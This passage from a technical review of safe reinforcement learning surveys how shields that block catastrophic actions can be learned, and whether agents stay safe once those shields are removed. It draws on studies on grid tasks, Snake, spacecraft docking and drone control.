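*Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) introduces ShieldPPO, which stores each fatal state-action pair in a table and adds a mask to PPO that blocks every pair in the table. This guarantees that the agent never repeats a recorded mistake, but it can still make each mistake once.

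The guarantee requires a finite set of states that the agent can recognise when it returns to them, and a table small enough to store. The agent must also learn immediately which action was the mistake. On the toy grid, an agent that learned the fatal step was south from B1 would block it after one fall, compared with 21 for the secure random walk. If it instead blamed the last action before each fall, it would fill the table with moves from C5 and never block the step onto the ice.

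Shperberg and colleagues suggest two ways to find the mistake that caused a failure. A simulator could work backwards from the failure to the point where it became unavoidable, or experts could investigate it, as they do after aircraft accidents. Both take effort, and using a simulator requires something close to a model of the environment.

The table is most useful when several agents or tasks share it. If ten agents on the ten-step bridge shared every mistake immediately, they would fall at most 20 times in total instead of up to 200 times. The table also stays valid when the goal moves, because it records only which actions are catastrophic. An agent looking for the new reward is therefore protected starting in its first episode. In tests on a toy environment, ShieldPPO made fewer catastrophic mistakes and earned higher average returns than PPO and several safe-learning methods. Its advantage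 was largest when agents shared experience or learned a series of tasks.

For large or continuous environments, Shperberg and colleagues consider replacing the table with a trained classifier. It could recognise dangers that no agent has met, but it could also forget known mistakes or block safe actions. Blocking a safe action can do serious harm when rewards are sparse. On the bridge, blocking one forward move would cut the agent off from its only reward and from the experience that could correct the error.

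### Learning a model from the agent's history

A learned model can cover situations that a table of individual mistakes cannot. Tappler and colleagues alternate between training the agent and learning a model:

1. Start with a model that has a single state in which nothing can go wrong. The first shield allows every action.
2. Train the agent for a fixed number of episodes with the current shield and record what happens.
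3. Reduce each recorded state to the information that matters for safety, using a function that the designer supplies.
4. Arrange the records in a tree and merge points whose continuations do not differ statistically. The result is a small Markov decision process.
5. Compute a new shield from this model and return to step 2.

Merging lets the agent apply what it learned in one situation to another. But it can also combine situations that look alike only because the agent has little data about them. The dynamic shields of Waga and colleagues use a similar method for deterministic environments, while the method of Tappler and colleagues allows for random outcomes.

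The shield blocks an action if its chance of staying safe over the next h steps is below λ times that of the safest action. With λ = 0.95 and a perfectly safe alternative, it allows actions with up to a 5% risk of becoming unsafe within those steps. This avoids the problem described in the earlier section on strict shields, where a risk-free wait action led the shield to block every risky one. But the probabilities are correct only for the learned model, so the method gives no guarantee for the real environment.

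### Learning from earlier failures

A shield can also learn from failures recorded before the learner starts training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses a dataset of safe and unsafe episodes to train a safety critic and a recovery policy. When the learner trains later, the recovery policy takes over whenever the critic rates a proposed action as too risky.

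An earlier method, Recovery RL, estimates the risk of failure if the learner carries on, so its critic blocks too many actions while the learner is unskilled. On the ten-step bridge, a random agent that has just stepped forward from position 5 has a 99.5% chance of falling before it reaches the goal. A critic based on this agent's risk would block the step. Zhang and colleagues instead use a critic that estimates the risk if the recovery policy takes over, which can be zero after the same step. They proved that their method allows at least as many safe policies as Recovery RL.

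They also proved that, in a deterministic environment, an exact critic can keep the agent out of every dead end if entering one always leads to failure within H steps. The method blocks any action whose estimated risk is at least γᴴ, where γ is the critic's discount factor. On the toy grid's ice, H is 5, so with γ = 0.9 the threshold is 0.59. With H = 100 it would be about 0.00003, which a neural network could hardly distinguish from zero. Raising γ to 0.99 would bring it back to 0.37. The proof doesn't cover closet-like dead ends, because entering one doesn't lead to failure.

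### When the possible outcomes are known

Designers sometimes know what each action can lead to, but not how likely each outcome is. A shield can then block a potentially dangerous action before the agent has tried it. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* starts from this knowledge, estimates the probabilities by counting how often each transition occurs during training, and periodically recomputes the shield.

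One version of the method uses a single smoothed estimate for each probability. For example, if an untried action has two possible outcomes, one safe and one fatal, a moderate amount of smoothing would put its risk at 50%. If one of the first ten tries were fatal, the estimate would fall to 17%. Other versions calculate a range for each probability. If the risk of an action lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield uses the top of the range and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the bottom and allows it.

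A robust shield can keep the agent from collecting the data needed to allow an action. Suppose the action's true risk of failure is 10% and the shield's limit is 20%. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an estimate, the agent needs about 265 tries before it can be 99% confident that the risk is below the limit, and it would fail in about 26 of them. An optimistic shield permits these tries and therefore the failures. If the action is on the only route to a sparse reward, a robust shield may prevent the agent from ever finding the reward.

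*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses data collected before training, from earlier runs or a simulator. It calculates a set of plausible outcome probabilities for each action and builds the shield for the worst case. With a chosen level of confidence, the agent's total risk stays below a limit both during and after training. The guarantee does not cover failures during data collection. The paper also shows that a shield based on a single estimate of each probability can break its safety limit.

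The shield controls the total risk by giving the agent a risk budget. Before each action, the agent assigns a budget to every state that could follow, and the worst-case average of these budgets must not exceed the current one. A failure state needs a budget of 1. Suppose a robot with a budget of 5% wants to cross a road. If the crossing is known to carry a 2% risk, the robot has about 3.1% left on the other side. If the data show only that the risk is between 1% and 3%, the shield assumes 3%, and the robot has about 2.1% left. Uncertainty therefore leaves the robot less budget for the rest of the way to its reward.

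The budget also resolves the coin-toss problem described by Heck and colleagues, in which the agent enters one of two rooms and the total risk may not exceed one half. Before the toss, the agent can assign a budget of 1 to the first room and 0 to the second, which allows it to take the fatal action only in the first room. Because the agent has committed to this split in advance, the shield no longer has to infer what the agent would have done in the other room. It can therefore permit every policy that is safe under the worst-case model and block all others.

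### Evidence on learning speed

These methods differ in how well they protect the agent at the start of training, and their experiments measured different things.

| Method | Protection in the first episode | Results relevant to learning speed |
|---|---|---|
| Secure random walk, Fatemi and colleagues | None | Far fewer episodes to learn the bridge task |
| Learned model, Tappler and colleagues | None | Clear benefit only on the largest grids with pits beside the route |
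| Table of mistakes, Shperberg and colleagues | Only from mistakes already in the table | Higher average returns than PPO |
| Recovery policy, Zhang and colleagues | Learned from earlier data | Better task performance than competing safe methods |
| *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* | Depends on how the shield treats uncertainty | Main questions concern safety and final reward, not speed |
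| *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* | Guaranteed with a chosen confidence | Returns improve with more data for the model |

The bridge result is the most direct evidence that an agent can learn to avoid dead ends quickly enough to find a distant reward sooner. But the task suits the method unusually well, because every wrong step leads to a failure that the agent can detect. The recovery policy and the robust shield start with better protection, but a fair measure of their learning speed must include the data collected beforehand.

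## Can the shield be switched off once the task is learned?

A designer may want to remove a shield after training because it blocks the best route, or because it takes computing time and has to track the state of the environment for as long as it runs. Carr and colleagues add that a policy is easier to verify formally without a shield. But an agent trained with a shield has no experience of the blocked actions, and in most experiments it was much less safe once the shield was gone. It did far better if the shield was removed gradually while training continued.

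### What a shielded agent doesn't learn

A masked policy-gradient update leaves the scores of blocked actions unchanged. Suppose a learner on the invented ten-step bridge starts with a score of 0 for every action and trains with the side moves masked until it goes forward 99% of the time. By then, the score is about 2.3 for going forward and −2.3 for going back, but still 0 for both side moves. When the mask is removed, softmax gives the side moves a combined probability of 17%, so the learner, which never fell during training, falls in 84% of its attempts.

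The agent still crosses the bridge in about one in six episodes, far more often than a random agent without a shield. If training continues, it receives plenty of rewards, and each successful crossing lowers the scores of the side moves.

With Q-learning, the side moves keep their starting estimate of 0. That estimate is too high only if some rewards are negative. If the only reward is at the goal, an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate will cross safely without the shield. But if each step gives a reward of −1 and the goal gives 5, going forward from the start is worth −5 without discounting, so the untested side moves look better and the agent steps into the river. A large penalty for falling would make no difference, because the agent has never received it.

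### Sudden and gradual removal

Carr and colleagues tested removal on their six partially observable tasks. They trained REINFORCE with the shield for 1,000 episodes, then removed it and continued training up to episode 5,000. They removed the shield either all at once or gradually, by applying it with a probability p that they lowered from 1 to 0. They kept the state estimator on in both cases. The table gives the number of safety violations, averaged over the six tasks, with at most one per episode.

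| Training | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden removal | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual removal | 27 | 5 |

All 1,867 violations after sudden removal must have occurred in the last 4,000 episodes, so the agent failed in about 47% of those episodes. The unshielded agent failed in 63% of its training episodes. The shielded phase therefore taught the agent only a little about avoiding danger. Its returns still stayed higher than the unshielded agent's, which Carr and colleagues attribute to its earlier experience of the sparse reward.

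That experience can also help the agent learn about danger later. Before the first success on the bridge, a fall earns 0, the same as every other outcome. Once the agent regularly reaches the goal, it misses a reward it would otherwise have collected when it falls, so it can learn to avoid falling even without a penalty.

Fading the shield out lets the agent learn this from fewer failures. If the shield is active on 90% of its steps, the agent from the bridge example reaches the goal in 84% of its episodes, compared with 16% if the shield is removed all at once. The occasional falls lower its preference for the side moves before it has to act without the shield.

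The shield helped keep the count down to 27 violations, because it still blocked some actions while p was above 0. The 5 violations after training are better evidence of what the agent had learned, if p had reached 0 by then. Both figures are averages for one algorithm on small grids.

### Shielded agents in the game Snake

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* tested shields on a two-player version of the computer game Snake. A player wins by eating all its apples before its opponent does, or by cutting the opponent off so that it crashes. The snakes choose a direction only at crossings, so while a snake is in a corridor, the shield calculates the risk of each exit from the next crossing. Looking 17 steps ahead took less than a second even in the worst case, but computing time grew exponentially with the number of steps.

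The researchers trained deep Q-learning agents for 270,000 steps with two sets of rewards. The cautious agent got 30 points for each apple and 100 for winning by eating apples. The reckless agent got 10 points for each apple and 100 for any win, which encouraged it to approach and cut off its opponent. Both had a 100-point penalty for losing a game.

Some agents trained with an ordinary shield, which blocked every move with a collision risk above 1%. Others trained with an informed shield, which also gave the learner a reward of −100 for each move it blocked, so the learner could lower its estimate of the move's value without trying it. One informed shield used the same 1% limit, and another blocked only moves with a risk above 50%. If every move exceeded the limit, the shields allowed the safest one.

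All the shielded agents earned more reward during training than the unshielded ones. Every 10,000 steps, the researchers paused training and had the current policy play 1,000 games without a shield. In these games, the agents that had trained without a shield generally had fewer collisions and earned more reward than those that had trained with one. The table shows how many games out of 1,000 the reckless agent won at the end of training.

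| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Ordinary shield, 1% limit | 698 | 906 |
| Informed shield, 1% limit | 776 | 919 |
| Informed shield, 50% limit | 741 | 925 |

With the 1% limit, the informed shield closed just under half of the gap between the ordinary shield and unshielded training, and with the 50% limit it closed a quarter. With the 1% limit, it also clearly reduced the cautious agent's collisions, but with the 50% limit it helped little.

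The researchers suggest that the penalties were hard to learn from because they applied to moves that might cause a collision later, whereas an unshielded agent gets its penalty when it crashes. The penalties were also crude. With the 1% limit, a move with a 2% risk of collision received the same penalty as losing the game.

The shield may also have changed which strategy was worth learning. The reckless agents that trained with a shield concentrated on cutting off their opponent. This brings a snake close to danger, but it is a good strategy when a shield prevents collisions. Penalizing blocked moves does little to discourage it, because the penalty doesn't apply when an agent enters a dangerous position and then makes a move the shield allows.

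With a shield on during play, all the agents won about equally often, including the one that had trained without a shield.

### Penalties for relying on the shield

When a shield replaces unsafe actions instead of masking them, the agent can come to rely on the corrections. To measure this, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents, with ten random seeds per setting, in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. In their main task, a spacecraft must dock with another without breaking speed limits. The shields switch to a backup controller, as in model predictive shielding. An implicit shield checks safety by simulating the backup controller, and an explicit one uses a safe region defined in advance.

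The table shows how often agents trained with PPO docked successfully. Some of them received a small penalty each time the shield intervened.

| Task and shield | Penalty | Success with shield | Success without shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D docking, implicit | No | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking, implicit | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| 3D docking, implicit | No | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking, implicit | Yes | 89% | 92% |
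| 2D docking, explicit | No | 85% | 83% |
| 2D docking, explicit | Yes | 88% | 89% |

Whether an agent became dependent on the shield varied with the random seed, even within one setting. The penalty made dependence less likely but did not rule it out.

Agents can also depend on the shield even when their success rate barely drops without it. In the fifth row, the agents docked almost as often without the shield, but they broke a safety rule on about 155 of the 230 steps in an average episode. With the penalty, they broke one on about 1 step in 700.

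How well a learner performs without its shield can depend heavily on the size of the penalty for corrections during training. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight with a safety filter, a shield that uses projection to keep the drone within its limits. The drone lost reward in proportion to the square of each correction. With the two smallest penalties, turning the filter off reduced the drone's return from about 213 to 11 and from 214 to 31, out of a possible 250. With penalties at least ten times larger, the return stayed the same. But the return measured only how closely the drone followed its path, and without the filter it still broke its limits at every penalty size. The paper therefore recommends leaving the filter on.

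*CBF-RL* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. In tests on over 1,000 random environments, agents trained with both a filter and a reward for safe behaviour could still reach their goal when the filter was off. Agents trained with the filter alone did much worse without it.

These tasks reward the agent for progress along the way, so it has rewards to weigh against the penalties from the start. On a sparse-reward task, early penalties can keep the agent from seeking the goal, so it seems safer to introduce them once the agent reaches the goal regularly. Gradually removing the shield has a similar effect, because the agent starts to experience failures only after it has had time to find the reward.

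### Why the results differ

The Snake study and Carr and colleagues tested different things, which is why their results seem to contradict each other. In Snake, the researchers removed the shield from a finished policy and tested it without further training. Carr and colleagues let their agents train for another 4,000 episodes after removing the shield. The agent from the bridge example would do badly in the first kind of test because it falls in 84% of its attempts, but with more training it could learn from the one episode in six where it succeeds. Carr and colleagues' agents also failed often when the shield was removed suddenly, so the results of both studies suggest that a shielded agent is unprepared to act alone.

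The unshielded agents in Snake were also much harder to outperform. They could earn points from the start by eating apples, so they didn't need a shield to find a reward, and they ended up winning 87% of their games. On Carr and colleagues' tasks, rewards were rare and the agents couldn't see their exact state. Unshielded agents there often failed even after training, so it was easier for a formerly shielded agent to do better.

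The agents also learned about danger in different ways. In Snake, agents with informed shields received a fixed penalty for each blocked move, whatever the move would have led to. Carr and colleagues' agents took some unsafe actions as the shield was gradually removed, and experienced the consequences. In some tasks these included a large penalty, while in Refuel and Evade an agent that failed only missed the reward.

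Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed. A useful test would fade out the shield in Snake while training continues, and freeze the policies on Carr and colleagues' tasks as soon as the shield is removed.

### Using a shield only for training

A temporary shield makes the most sense when the agent can't find the reward without one and some later failures are acceptable. If an unshielded agent already finds the reward, training without a shield may produce a safer policy. Hamilton and colleagues found that agents trained without a shield, but with penalties for violations, were consistently among the best when tested without one. But their docking task rewarded every move towards the target, so it didn't test whether such agents could find a distant reward.

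The evidence favours removing the shield gradually, after the agent has learned to reach the goal, and continuing to train until it acts safely alone. Tests along the way should count violations as well as rewards and cover several random seeds. If the shield still intervenes often, the agent may not be ready to act without it. In the fifth row of Hamilton and colleagues' docking table, for example, agents needed corrections on 242 of 349 steps.

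If even a few failures are unacceptable, the shield has to stay on, because removing it gradually still led to violations in Carr and colleagues' tests. Keeping it on may reduce performance only slightly. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a sufficiently permissive filter does not lower a learner's eventual performance. In its experiments, agents trained with a filter did at least as well as unconstrained ones. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) recommends using the same filter in training and deployment, so that the agent learns strategies that rarely trigger it.
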